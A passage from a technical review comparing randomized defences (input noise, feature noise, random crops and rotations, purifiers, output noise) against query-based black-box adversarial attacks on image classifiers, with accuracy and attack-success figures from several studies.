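Larger patches also make Square more effective against RND. With ν = 0.02 on VGG-16, Square failed on 21.5% of images when its patch-size setting was 0.1 and on 10.5% when it was 0.5. Without a defence, the larger setting is worse because it raises the mean number of queries from 65 to 151. The best setting against an undefended model is therefore not the best against RND, so a test that keeps the attack's usual settings makes the defence look stronger than it is.

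Byun and colleagues describe a related tactic called threshold selection, which comes from the study of noisy optimisation. The attacker accepts a change only if it improves the score by more than a set amount, and so ignores small differences that could be noise. They point out that, when the attacker is estimating gradients, this amounts to using larger random steps.

Larger steps can also weaken an attack. The arctangent formula assumes a linear margin, but the margin of a real network curves over a long enough step, so the attacker measures the average slope over a wide region instead of the slope at the current image. In random search, a large change may overshoot an improvement that a smaller one would have found. On undefended ImageNet models, Qin and colleagues found that raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the attack failure rate from about 5% to 22.8% for NES and to 25.7% for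 Bandit. They report that attacks get markedly worse beyond about 0.01 for gradient estimation and 0.3 for Square's patch setting.

If attackers can't usefully go far beyond μ = 0.01, the defender can keep the ratio above 1 by adding noise well above 0.01. At ν = 0.02 the ratio is only 2, which is too low to stop NES. Qin and colleagues therefore wanted to use ν = 0.05, but an ordinary network loses too much accuracy at that level, so they first had to fine-tune the model on noisy images.

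### A re-test from 2026

In Fu and colleagues' ImageNet test, 2,500 queries of Square left an undefended WideResNet with 1.6% accuracy. In the same test, accuracy under attack was 53.3% with RND at ν = 0.02.

The 2021 failure rates for the same attack and noise level are much lower. Square failed on 26.4% of pictures against Inception v3 with the small patch setting. After Qin and colleagues tuned the attack, it failed on only 10.1% against a ResNet-50. When the tuned attack succeeded, it took 82 queries on average, compared with 77 on the undefended model, so RND barely slowed it down.

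The 2026 re-test confirms that RND still disrupts a strong, unmodified attack. Its higher figure doesn't show that RND works better than Qin and colleagues thought, because the re-test used a different network, a quarter of the query budget and an attack with its standard acceptance rule.

### Can noise of 0.01 hold off a million queries?

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) makes the far bolder claim that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or less can stop attackers who have a million queries, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The claim covers CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

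Their noise goes into the output scores, so the figure doesn't apply to RND at ν = 0.01. With input noise, the error rate doesn't depend on how steep the margin is, but output noise stays the same size however little the scores react to a step. If the model is very confident about an image, a small step may change the scores by much less than 0.01, and the noise then hides the change almost completely.

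Aithal and Li express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared size of the true signal divided by the squared size of the noise. In their analysis of NES, the ratio is at most 2L²μ²/σ², where σ is the size of the output noise. They then imagine an attacker who follows the same path with and without noise, and calculate how many more steps the noisy attack takes. When the signal is weak, this increase is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio.

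For a small CIFAR-10 network, with μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, they get a factor of about 5,000. An undefended attack needs roughly 1,000 queries, so the total is about 5 million queries. For ImageNet, with μ = 0.00001, the factor is about 90 billion. An undefended attack there needs roughly 100,000 queries, so the total is about 9 × 10¹⁵ queries.

These totals depend heavily on the steps being tiny. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with μ², a step ten times larger reduces the factor about a hundredfold, as long as the scores still respond linearly. The CIFAR-10 estimate would then drop from 5 million queries to about 50,000. Aithal and Li reply that larger steps make the gradient estimate worse. Steps that are large enough do, but in experiments by Qin and colleagues, NES worked just as well on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with steps of 0.01 as with steps of 0.001.

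A similar correction to the ImageNet estimate would still leave it at around nine billion queries, even with steps a thousand times larger. But the estimate appears to be based on how much the score of an average wrong class changes, and with a thousand classes that score is close to zero. An untargeted attacker watches the true class's score, which usually changes much more.

Aithal and Li's experiments support part of the claim. On ImageNet, with a limit of a million queries, noise of 0.01 cut the success rate of targeted NES from 100% to 2%. GenAttack, which evolves a population of altered images, fell from 100% to zero under the same limit. On CIFAR-10, however, they limited every targeted score-based attack to 100,000 queries or fewer, so the claim of a million there is extrapolated from the formula.

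Other results in the same paper contradict the general claim. P-RGF, an untargeted attack that uses a substitute model to guide its gradient estimates, still succeeded on 36% of ImageNet images against Inception v3 with noise of 0.01, and on 56% against a ResNet-50. Aithal and Li attribute its success partly to the high distortion limit in the original attack code.

The Boundary attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 88% of CIFAR-10 images at the same noise level. The defence hardly changed the distortion or the number of queries, which was about 1.06 million per image. Aithal and Li respond that a realistic limit on queries would prevent this attack, but 1.06 million is barely above the budget their defence was supposed to withstand.

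## How much clean accuracy does the noise cost, and how can the loss be reduced?

RND perturbs ordinary queries in the same way as an attacker's, so some images that the undefended model classifies correctly get the wrong label. The loss in accuracy depends on how many images lie close to a boundary between two classes.

### When one noisy pass changes the label

Take an image x with a positive margin f(x), and suppose that the margin is linear nearby, with gradient ∇f. After the defender adds the noise νv, the margin becomes

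f(x + νv) = f(x) + ν ∇f · v

Each component of v is an independent standard normal number, so ∇f · v is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ‖∇f‖. The noisy margin therefore varies around f(x) with a standard deviation of ν‖∇f‖, and the label is wrong whenever it falls below zero:

chance of a wrong label = Φ(−f(x) / (ν‖∇f‖))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a linear margin, f(x)/‖∇f‖ is the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary, so the chance of an error depends only on the ratio of that distance to ν.

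| Margin, in noise standard deviations | Distance to the boundary at ν = 0.02 | Chance that one answer is wrong | Chance that one of two answers is wrong and the other right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.13% | 0.27% |

Nearly all the accuracy loss comes from images very close to a decision boundary. An image 0.06 away is very unlikely to be misclassified because of the noise, even though this distance is small compared with the usual ℓ2 attack budget of 1 on CIFAR-10. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* similarly concludes that noise inside the network mainly puts images with a small margin and a large gradient at risk.

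The formula describes real networks fairly well, even though they are not linear. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used a white-box attack to search for the nearest misclassified point. In a linear model, that point would be 2.33 noise standard deviations away, and most images came close to this. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than the formula predicts.

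Qin and colleagues show instead that averaging over the noise changes the margin by at most νL√d. This bound is little help in estimating accuracy, because single draws still produce wrong labels when the margin is linear, even though the average doesn't change.

Noise also corrects some mistakes, because it can move an image from just on the wrong side of a boundary to the right side. Accuracy falls only because a good classifier has more images just on the right side than just on the wrong side. If the number of images changes smoothly across the boundary, the number of correct labels lost grows roughly in proportion to ν, while the net loss (labels lost minus labels gained) grows with ν². Doubling the noise should therefore roughly quadruple the drop in accuracy.

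### Measured losses

At ν = 0.02, Qin and colleagues' WideResNet lost 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and their ResNet-50 lost 1.9 on ImageNet. Dashtbani and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 on four networks, and also ran the Square attack at each noise level:

| Network | Accuracy lost, ν = 0.01 | Accuracy lost, ν = 0.02 | Square success, ν = 0.01 | Square success, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
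| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 points | 0.51 points | 69.4% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 points | 3.44 points | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.06 points | 3.95 points | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.9 points | 2.1 points | 85.9% | 75.5% |

Doubling the noise multiplied the accuracy loss by 3.7 to 4.6 on the three CIFAR-10 networks, close to the predicted factor of four, but by only 2.3 on ImageNet.

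VGG-16 lost about an eighth as much accuracy as the WideResNet, probably because images lie further from its decision boundaries. It was also harder to attack without a defence, since Square needed 261 queries on average, compared with 119 for the WideResNet. Without noise, VGG-16 is the least accurate of the three CIFAR-10 networks, at 91.80% compared with 96.20% for the WideResNet, but at ν = 0.02 the gap shrinks from 4.4 points to about 1. An operator who chooses a more accurate network and then adds noise may therefore lose most of the accuracy advantage.

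The higher noise level reduces accuracy further but doesn't always add much protection. For the WideResNet, raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and Square's success rate by 5.6 points. Bandit's success rate rose from 49.5% to 59.1%, as it had in Byun and colleagues' ImageNet test.

Networks with the same architecture can also lose different amounts of accuracy. Qin and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 lost 3.0 points, while the one Dashtbani and colleagues trained separately lost 3.95, so an operator can't rely on a published figure for the same architecture.

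ImageNet networks seem to lose less accuracy than the better CIFAR-10 networks, but this is partly because net losses are being counted. Fu and colleagues started from 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each model had classified correctly, so noise could only lower accuracy. Noise at ν = 0.02 changed the labels of 4.2% of these pictures on a WideResNet, 4.3% on RegNet-Y and 2.5% on MaxViT-T. At ν = 0.01, it changed 2.6%, 2.3% and 1.4%, so the number of changed labels grew roughly in line with ν, as expected.

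If a model is 75% accurate, losing 4% of its correct labels would by itself lower accuracy by 3 points. The measured net loss for ResNet-50 was about 2 points, which suggests that noise corrected the labels of roughly one picture in a hundred. This is only a rough comparison because the networks differ. On CIFAR-10, a 96% accurate model has few mistakes for the noise to correct, so nearly every correct label lost lowers the measured accuracy.

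### Fine-tuning on noisy images

If losses kept growing with ν², the noise of 0.05 that Qin and colleagues wanted to use would lower the clean accuracy of Dashtbani and colleagues' WideResNet by about 25 points. The alternative is to make the model less sensitive to noise before adding any.

Gaussian augmentation fine-tuning (GF) continues training an existing model on its training images, with fresh Gaussian noise added to each one. The model learns to give a noisy image its original label. In the formula, this training increases the margin relative to its gradient, so a larger ν produces the same chance of error as a smaller ν did before. Qin and colleagues use the name RND-GF for a fine-tuned model combined with noise at query time.

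Qin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 WideResNet for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 20 epochs and then fell back to zero. They give the training noise as N(0, 0.1I), which literally means a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. Even if they meant a standard deviation of 0.1, the training noise was twice as strong as the noise they later used in the defence. For ImageNet, they downloaded a ResNet-50 that other researchers had fine-tuned with stronger noise.

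The table shows accuracy and the failure rates of the tuned NES and Square attacks from Qin and colleagues' main comparison. RND uses ν = 0.02. RND-GF and RND-AT use ν = 0.05, and RND-AT adds the noise to an adversarially trained model.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: NES / Square attacks that failed | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: NES / Square attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
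| None | 96.60% | 1% / 2% | 74.90% | 0% / 0% |
| RND | 93.60% | 5.0% / 11.6% | 73.00% | 24.5% / 10.1% |
| GF without noise at query time | 91.72% | 40.7% / 6.1% | 74.70% | 3% / 0% |
| RND-GF | 92.40% | 51.6% / 37.8% | 71.15% | 42.1% / 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 80.7% / 49.9% | 61.60% | 72.4% / 15.9% |
| RND-AT | 87.40% | 84.2% / 73.0% | 58.15% | 86.4% / 38.6% |

RND-GF looks like a good trade-off on CIFAR-10, where it is 1.2 points less accurate than RND but stops more than three times as many Square attacks. On ImageNet, it is 1.85 points less accurate than RND, and the share of Square attacks it stops is only 4.5 percentage points higher. But the attacks that succeed need a mean of 1,010 queries instead of 82.

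The main cause of the accuracy loss differs by dataset. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The model had trained on noisy images, and adding noise at query time recovered 0.7 points. The training noise may have been too strong, in which case fine-tuning with weaker noise would reduce the loss. On ImageNet, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the noise at query time lowered it by 3.55.

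Fine-tuning has limits at higher noise levels. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean test images.

### Does a model that ignores the noise still confuse attackers?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that training a model to ignore the noise recovers accuracy but should also remove the protection, since a random defence works because the model reacts to the randomness. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on noisy images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet and attacked it before and after. With noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost always failed on the original model and succeeded far more often on the fine-tuned one.

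The objection applies less strongly to RND-GF. Gao and colleagues used white-box attacks and took a vote over 500 predictions, whereas attackers of RND-GF see only one noisy score per query. Their proof also uses noise with a non-zero average, which shifts every input in one direction, and part of the recovery comes from correcting that shift. RND's noise averages zero, so it has no such shift to correct.

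Fine-tuning should also do little to weaken the defence against NES, because a model that reacts less to the defender's Gaussian noise also reacts less to the attacker's Gaussian trial steps. For a linear margin, the two effects cancel, and the attacker's error rate still depends only on ν/μ. Square uses uniform patches instead. A network could learn to ignore fine-grained noise and still respond strongly to patches, which would make Square's comparisons more reliable at the same ν. This may be why RND-GF gains so little against Square on ImageNet.

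Qin and colleagues changed the model and the noise level together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. A direct test would run the same attacks at the same ν on the original and the fine-tuned model. On CIFAR-10, most of RND-GF's resistance to NES remained without any noise at query time (40.7% of attacks failed, compared with 51.6% with noise).

### Is 50 epochs still light?

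Fine-tuning with noise is worthwhile in computing terms for a busy service, which would soon recover the computation it takes. Ford and colleagues trained the same WideResNet design with noise from the start for 200 epochs, about four times as many as fine-tuning needs. One training step on an image requires roughly as much computation as three ordinary passes. Fifty epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images equal about 7.5 million passes, or 75,000 queries to a defence that votes over 100 copies. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the equivalent is about 1.9 million such queries.

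The harder requirements are access to the weights, suitable training data, and retesting, which is needed because the fine-tuned model makes different mistakes from the old one. An operator who rents a model from another company may have neither the weights nor the data. RND-GF is lightweight compared with adversarial training, but unlike RND, it can't be added to a model without further training.

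### Adding noise to an adversarially trained model

An operator who already has an adversarially trained model can add noise without further training. These models tolerate noise of 0.05 because adversarial training moves the decision boundaries further from the images. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered accuracy from 89.48% to 87.40% and raised the failure rate of Square attacks from 49.9% to 73.0%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 61.60% to 58.15%, and the attack's failure rate rose from 15.9% to 38.6%.

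That is a much better trade-off than RND gives on an ordinary model. Square was also the most successful of the seven attacks against both RND-AT models, so an attacker would not have done better with any of the other six. Parametric Noise Injection, which also combines adversarial training with noise, had nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy (87.20%) but stopped only 61.2% of Square attacks.

The total loss of clean accuracy remains large, at 9.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.75 points on ImageNet compared with the undefended model. Most of this loss comes from adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model also learned from extra unlabelled images, so a developer without such data might start from a lower accuracy.

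### What the average hides

With RND, many images fail only some of the time, so a 2-point drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the same 2% of images always fail. Someone who submits the same photograph twice can get two different labels, and the scores will change even when the label doesn't.

The noise puts more images at risk of a wrong label than the average error rate suggests. If images are spread evenly near the boundary, the number with at least a 2% chance of a wrong label is about five times the number mislabelled on any one pass. If 4% of correct labels changed per pass, about a fifth of the images would carry that risk. Sending an image with a 2.3% chance of error through the system 30 times would give an even chance of at least one wrong answer. This matters little for sorting holiday photographs, but it would be hard to justify in a system that decides whether to accept an identity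 document.

Some classes probably lose more accuracy than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured each class's accuracy under randomised smoothing in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, noise of 0.12 cut the median class's accuracy from 91% to 15%, while the best class reached 100%. The network was evidently misclassifying many noisy images from other classes as that one.

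Noise training reduced the imbalance between classes but did not remove it. At the same noise level, accuracy was 67% for cats and 92% for cars. With training and test noise of 1.0, the worst class scored 20.8% and the best 72.8%. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that when other classes surround a class's region, noise can carry its images across the boundary in many directions, and smoothing shrinks the region.

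These experiments used at least six times as much noise as RND at ν = 0.02, so the gaps with RND should be much smaller. Qin and colleagues report only average accuracy for RND, but an operator can easily check whether some classes lose more accuracy than others by running a labelled test set through the defended model several times and counting the errors in each class.

Fine-tuning can introduce losses that a test on clean images won't detect. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet network with one trained on Gaussian noise. Noise training raised accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% on foggy images and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast. An outdoor camera system could therefore pass a clean-accuracy test after fine-tuning and still do worse in fog.

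## Does it help to randomise the features or transform the image instead?

RND adds noise to the pixels. Other defences also randomise each query once, but in different ways. Some add noise between the network's layers. Others crop or rotate the image by a random amount, or repair it with a random mix of small networks.

### Noise between the layers

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced Randomized Feature Defense, which adds noise to the features at one or more layers chosen by the operator. For each query, the defence draws a Gaussian number for every feature at a chosen layer, adds it, and passes the noisy features to the next layer. The main experiments add noise only at the penultimate layer.

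The analysis assumes that the defended model's average output over many draws of noise equals the original model's output. This is exactly true of the logits if only a linear layer follows the noise, because positive and negative errors then cancel. Otherwise it is an approximation that gets worse as the noise grows. The paper counts an attack as successful if the average output favours a wrong class. Under the assumption, the defended model therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original, although the noise makes them harder to find.

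The paper's Theorem 1 extends the sign-error argument for input noise, again for a linear margin and Gaussian steps. The effect of the attacker's step still depends on the gradient with respect to the pixels, ‖∇ₓf‖, but the effect of the defender's noise now depends on the gradient with respect to the features at the noisy layer, ‖∇ₕf‖. With ν and μ as standard deviations, as in RND, the error rate becomes

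chance of a wrong sign = (1/π) · arctan(√2 · (ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕf‖/‖∇ₓf‖)

For input noise, the two gradients are the same and the last ratio is 1.

The paper uses ν and μ for variances, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with RND's, which are standard deviations. RND's 0.02 would be 0.0004 in the paper's notation, and quadrupling the paper's ν only doubles the size of the noise.

As with input noise, the error rate levels off as it approaches 50%. When ν = μ, doubling the gradient ratio from 1 to 2 raises the error rate from 30% to 39%, but doubling the ratio again to 4 raises the error rate only to 44%.

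### Which layer should get the noise?

A high gradient ratio alone does not make a layer a better place to add noise, although the theorem seems to suggest that it does. The chance that noise changes an ordinary user's label also depends on ν‖∇ₕf‖. If a defender moves the noise to a layer where every image's gradient is twice as large, they must halve ν to keep the same accuracy, which returns the attacker's error rate to its original value.

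Feature noise can beat input noise only if gradients vary helpfully between images, ideally being small for images close to a decision boundary and large for the rest. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* compared layers of VGG-19, an older image network, at noise levels that would each lower accuracy by about 1%. The early layers were about as good as the input, and the deeper ones were better.

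The paper concludes that noise in a deeper layer is "consistently more effective", but some of its results contradict this. On VGG-19, accuracy under the Square attack was 28.9% with noise in block 1, 71.7% in block 8 and only 53.8% in block 15. On ViT, a vision transformer, accuracy under Square was 77.3% with noise in layer 1 and 48.3% with noise of the same size in layer 11. Noise of a fixed size reduces accuracy by different amounts in different layers, so the ViT figures don't show which layer is best, but they do show that an operator should test several.

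The gradient ratio also changes during an attack, because both gradients depend on the current image. The paper measured it on VGG-19 before and after one gradient step towards a wrong label, and it rose. If the rise continued, the defence would get stronger as the attack proceeds, but one step is limited evidence about an attack that takes thousands. The paper doesn't explain the rise. One possible reason is that the ratio is high when the layers before the noise respond weakly to small changes in the image, and an attacker who has already exploited the most responsive directions may be left with weaker ones.

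### Feature noise against input noise

For a fair comparison, the paper adjusted both kinds of noise so that they reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The table gives its results for a target loss of about two percentage points, using 1,000 images from each collection and 10,000 queries per image. DeiT is another vision transformer. The attack columns show the accuracy remaining with input noise and with feature noise.

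| Network | Clean accuracy: none / input / feature | Square: input / feature | NES: input / feature | SignHunter: input / feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 97.66% / 95.98% / 95.95% | 48.8% / 52.8% | 85.4% / 86.2% | 26.0% / 30.6% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 96.28% / 94.92% / 94.93% | 27.1% / 58.4% | 58.0% / 77.9% | 21.8% / 42.4% |
| DeiT, CIFAR-10 | 98.40% / 96.59% / 96.29% | 67.6% / 67.9% | 90.0% / 88.3% | 39.2% / 43.4% |
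| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.86% / 95.80% / 95.96% | 61.2% / 62.7% | 87.0% / 85.6% | 33.3% / 40.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.37% / 78.46% / 78.43% | 39.8% / 41.5% | 41.5% / 40.6% | 47.2% / 49.3% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 74.21% / 71.43% / 71.21% | 17.8% / 22.2% | 11.5% / 28.4% | 27.1% / 32.8% |
| DeiT, ImageNet | 82.00% / 79.60% / 79.76% | 66.0% / 69.0% | 67.1% / 65.3% | 64.3% / 64.3% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 79.15% / 77.09% / 77.18% | 60.9% / 62.9% | 59.2% / 58.1% | 52.7% / 55.3% |

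Both kinds of noise helped a great deal, since Square cut accuracy to 0.2% or less on all of these networks when they had no defence. Feature noise was never worse than input noise against the most effective of the three attacks on each network, which is the one an attacker would choose. However, only VGG-19 gained much from feature noise over input noise (20.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.7 on ImageNet). The other six gains ranged from zero to 7.4 points, and with 1,000 images a difference of two points could be chance.

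An attacker can also adapt to feature noise, as to RND, by using larger patches in Square. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, raising the patch setting from 0.05 to 0.3 cut the defended ViT's accuracy from 63.9% to 51.9%. The defended VGG-19's accuracy fell less, from 61.0% to 54.9%.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested feature noise again in 2026, alongside the input noise covered in the previous section. With feature noise on a ResNet-18, Square succeeded on 70.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy fell by 0.64 points. With input noise of 0.01, Square succeeded on 89.8%, and accuracy fell slightly more. On ImageNet, feature noise reduced Square's success rate to 77.5% and accuracy by only 0.2 points. Input noise reduced the success rate to 75.5%, but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

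This result reversed on VGG-16. Feature noise lowered accuracy by 2.99 points and input noise by 0.51, while the Square attack succeeded almost equally often against both (54.4% and 55.1%). The biggest gains in the original experiments were on the closely related VGG-19, so results may not carry over even within one family of networks.

The advantage on ImageNet also depended on the attack. Bandit succeeded on 67.5% of pictures with feature noise and 53.2% with input noise of 0.01. When Dashtbani and colleagues switched to an ℓ2 budget of 5, Square succeeded on 68.4% with feature noise and 30.1% with the same input noise. An operator who chose feature noise because of the ℓ∞ results would be much more exposed to this attack than with input noise.

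Feature noise takes almost no computing time, but it needs more preparation than RND. Features have no common scale, so the right noise level differs between networks. After a separate search for each network, the re-test used standard deviations of 0.35 for VGG-16, 0.7 for a WideResNet, 2.5 for ResNet-18 and 3.0 for ResNet-50. The operator therefore needs access to the network's internals and a set of test attacks for tuning.

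### Cropping and rotating the image

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, replace the noise with one of two geometric changes. Random crop-resize cuts out a region of random size, with a limit of 80% of the image, and stretches it back to the original dimensions. Random rotation turns the image by an angle between −10 and 10 degrees. If t₁ and t₂ are two such random changes, an attacker who tries a step μu sees

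f(t₁(x + μu)) − f(t₂(x))

The attacker's pattern lands on slightly different pixels each time, and the rest of the image moves too. Both effects change the score, so the attacker can't tell how much of the change came from the step.

A network can tolerate these changes if it was trained on similar ones. Developers often crop, flip or rotate training images while keeping the labels the same, so that the network learns to ignore position and angle. Without such training, the network may misclassify even an unattacked image after a crop or rotation. Consistent with this, rotation did not reduce the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with rotations, but it reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained without them by 2.5 points.

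For the main comparison, Ali and colleagues used a strong form of the Square attack that tries 10,000 changes per image and averages ten answers for each, making 100,000 queries in total. On ImageNet, 27.5% of images survived the attack with crop-resize and 25.6% with rotation, compared with 18.1% for RND and 9.8% without randomness. On CIFAR-10, the three random defences differed by less than one percentage point, with 53.5% for crop-resize and RND and 54.4% for rotation.

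Ali and colleagues judged each attack by a combined prediction from ten random passes, so these aren't results for a defence that runs the model once per query. All their networks had already undergone adversarial training. They also ran smaller tests with a single pass. The table shows accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where the attacker averaged 50 answers per step, and for 200 ImageNet pictures, where the attacker averaged ten.

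| Defence added to adversarial training | CIFAR-10: 50 passes | CIFAR-10: one pass | ImageNet: 10 passes | ImageNet: one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always one pass) | 36.1% | 36.1% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| RND | 46.1% | 37.4% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| Random crop-resize | 48.4% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| Random rotation | 49.8% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% |

With one pass on CIFAR-10, crop-resize was almost ten points worse than no randomness, while RND and rotation barely helped. Single-pass rotation also lowered clean accuracy from 82.7% to 79.4%. On ImageNet, crop-resize and rotation both still beat RND, though 200 pictures are too few to rank the two.

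Part of the drop occurs because, with a single pass, the attack counts as successful as soon as one random draw gives a wrong label. An image with only a 0.1% chance of a wrong label per draw will almost certainly get one within 10,000 trials, even if the attacker's changes have no effect. One wrong label is enough for an attacker who needs to get past a filter once, but it is much less useful to one who needs an image that works every time.

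Ali and colleagues therefore ran another version of Square that keeps lowering the margin after the first wrong label, and judged the final images over 100 passes through the model. Crop-resize then kept 62.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.3% for RND. The transformations seem to make reliable adversarial examples harder to find, but an operator who runs the model only once may not get the same protection.

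The study also compared the transformations with feature noise on the 200 ImageNet pictures, again using ten passes. Accuracy under attack was 24.5% with feature noise, 31.5% with crop-resize and 29.0% with rotation. Feature noise left clean accuracy at 75.0%, the same as without randomness, while the transformations lowered it by about three points, so the noise was probably too weak for a fair comparison.

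### Repairing the image with a random mix of networks

Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. In *PuriDefense*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) use small networks that encode a patch of the image and then rebuild each pixel's colour from its surroundings. They trained these purifiers to recover original images from adversarial versions made with white-box attacks. They varied the attack and the encoder's design and size to get 12 purifiers for each image collection.

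For each query, the defence splits the image into patches and sends each patch through the encoder of a randomly chosen purifier. It then combines the results into one repaired image and runs the classifier once. Each patch goes through only one encoder, so adding purifiers increases the variety of repairs without adding computation.

The random choice matters more than the repair. In the table, DISCO is an earlier purifier of the same kind, used without randomness. The attack is Square with 2,500 queries. Its ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, both smaller than the usual 0.05.

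| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean / under attack | ImageNet: clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% / 0.9% | 76.5% / 5.2% |
| DISCO, one fixed purifier | 86.3% / 2.1% | 67.7% / 5.1% |
| Input noise of 0.041 | 77.1% / 60.5% | 64.7% / 60.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% / 67.3% | 57.5% / 46.8% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% / 67.8% | 66.7% / 59.1% |
| PuriDefense with adversarial training | 84.6% / 78.7% | 57.8% / 53.2% |

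A fixed purifier gave almost no protection, because the attacker can treat the purifier and classifier as one deterministic model and attack it as usual. Random purifiers raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 67.8%.

PuriDefense lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.8 on ImageNet, although Guo and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to the undefended model's. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave about the same robustness with slightly better accuracy. On ImageNet, PuriDefense was more robust than adversarial training and nine points more accurate. But compared with plain input noise on ImageNet, it was only two points more accurate on clean images and slightly less robust to attack.

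They timed the defence on one RTX 4090 graphics card, one image at a time, with pools of one to ten purifiers. They published the times as graphs, without figures in milliseconds. The defence's time stayed flat as the pool grew, while DISCO's rose almost in proportion to the number of purifiers it used. They had also made each purifier about four times faster by removing parts needed only for enlarging images.

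PuriDefense's running time is flat, but it still adds overhead because every query must go through a purifier as well as the classifier. Guo and colleagues themselves rate its inference overhead as medium, compared with low for random noise. The operator must also train the purifiers. It needs far less computation than voting over 100 copies, but it doesn't meet the aim of adding almost nothing to each query. Its robustness to an informed attacker is also uncertain, since the experiments didn't include one who averages repeated answers.

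### Random resizing against attacks that slow the model

*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses random resizing to defend against attacks that make vision transformers do more computation. These models divide an image into patches and represent each one as a token. Some save computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. An attacker can alter an image so that every token seems equally important, which forces the model to keep more of them. The attacker in this study had the model's weights and prepared each image in advance, so random resizing could not work by corrupting scores returned to the attacker.

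MOAT resizes each image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and crops or pads it back to its original size. It then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood and applies JPEG compression. Resizing misaligns the attacker's pattern with the patches, while the median filter and compression remove fine detail. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures with DeiT-Small, the attack raised the computation per image from 3.12 to 3.98 billion operations, and MOAT reduced it to 3.26 billion.

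The defence added only 0.15% to the computation of the full DeiT-Small model and 0.57% to that of the smaller DeiT-Tiny. But it reduced clean accuracy substantially, from 83.5% to 76.5% on DeiT-Small and from 79.0% to 67.4% on DeiT-Tiny. A gentler setting kept clean accuracy at 79.1% on DeiT-Small, but the attack was more effective against it.

Goyal and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have to average over many random resizings and work around the JPEG step, which would slow the attack. They didn't run such an attack, so the results apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

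## Can the scores be randomised while the predicted label stays fixed?

Noise added to the input or the features passes through later layers of the network, so the defender can't control its effect on the label. Once the network has computed the scores, the defender can see which class scored highest and change the scores while keeping that class highest. The output noise that Aithal and Li proposed in 2021 is applied at this stage, but it adds separate noise to each class's score, so it can still swap the order of two classes with similar scores.

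### Adding noise only to uncertain answers

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use noise that is ten times stronger but add it to fewer answers. Their defence has a threshold θ and a noise level σ. If the highest score is above θ, the defender returns the scores unchanged. Otherwise, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every score, clips the results to between 0 and 1, and returns those scores or the new top label. (The paper calls these values "softmax logits", but they are scores, not raw logits.)

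Most ordinary images get a high top score. To move an image from one class to another, an attacker usually has to pass through a region where no class scores highly, and the noise is meant to misdirect the attacker's search there.

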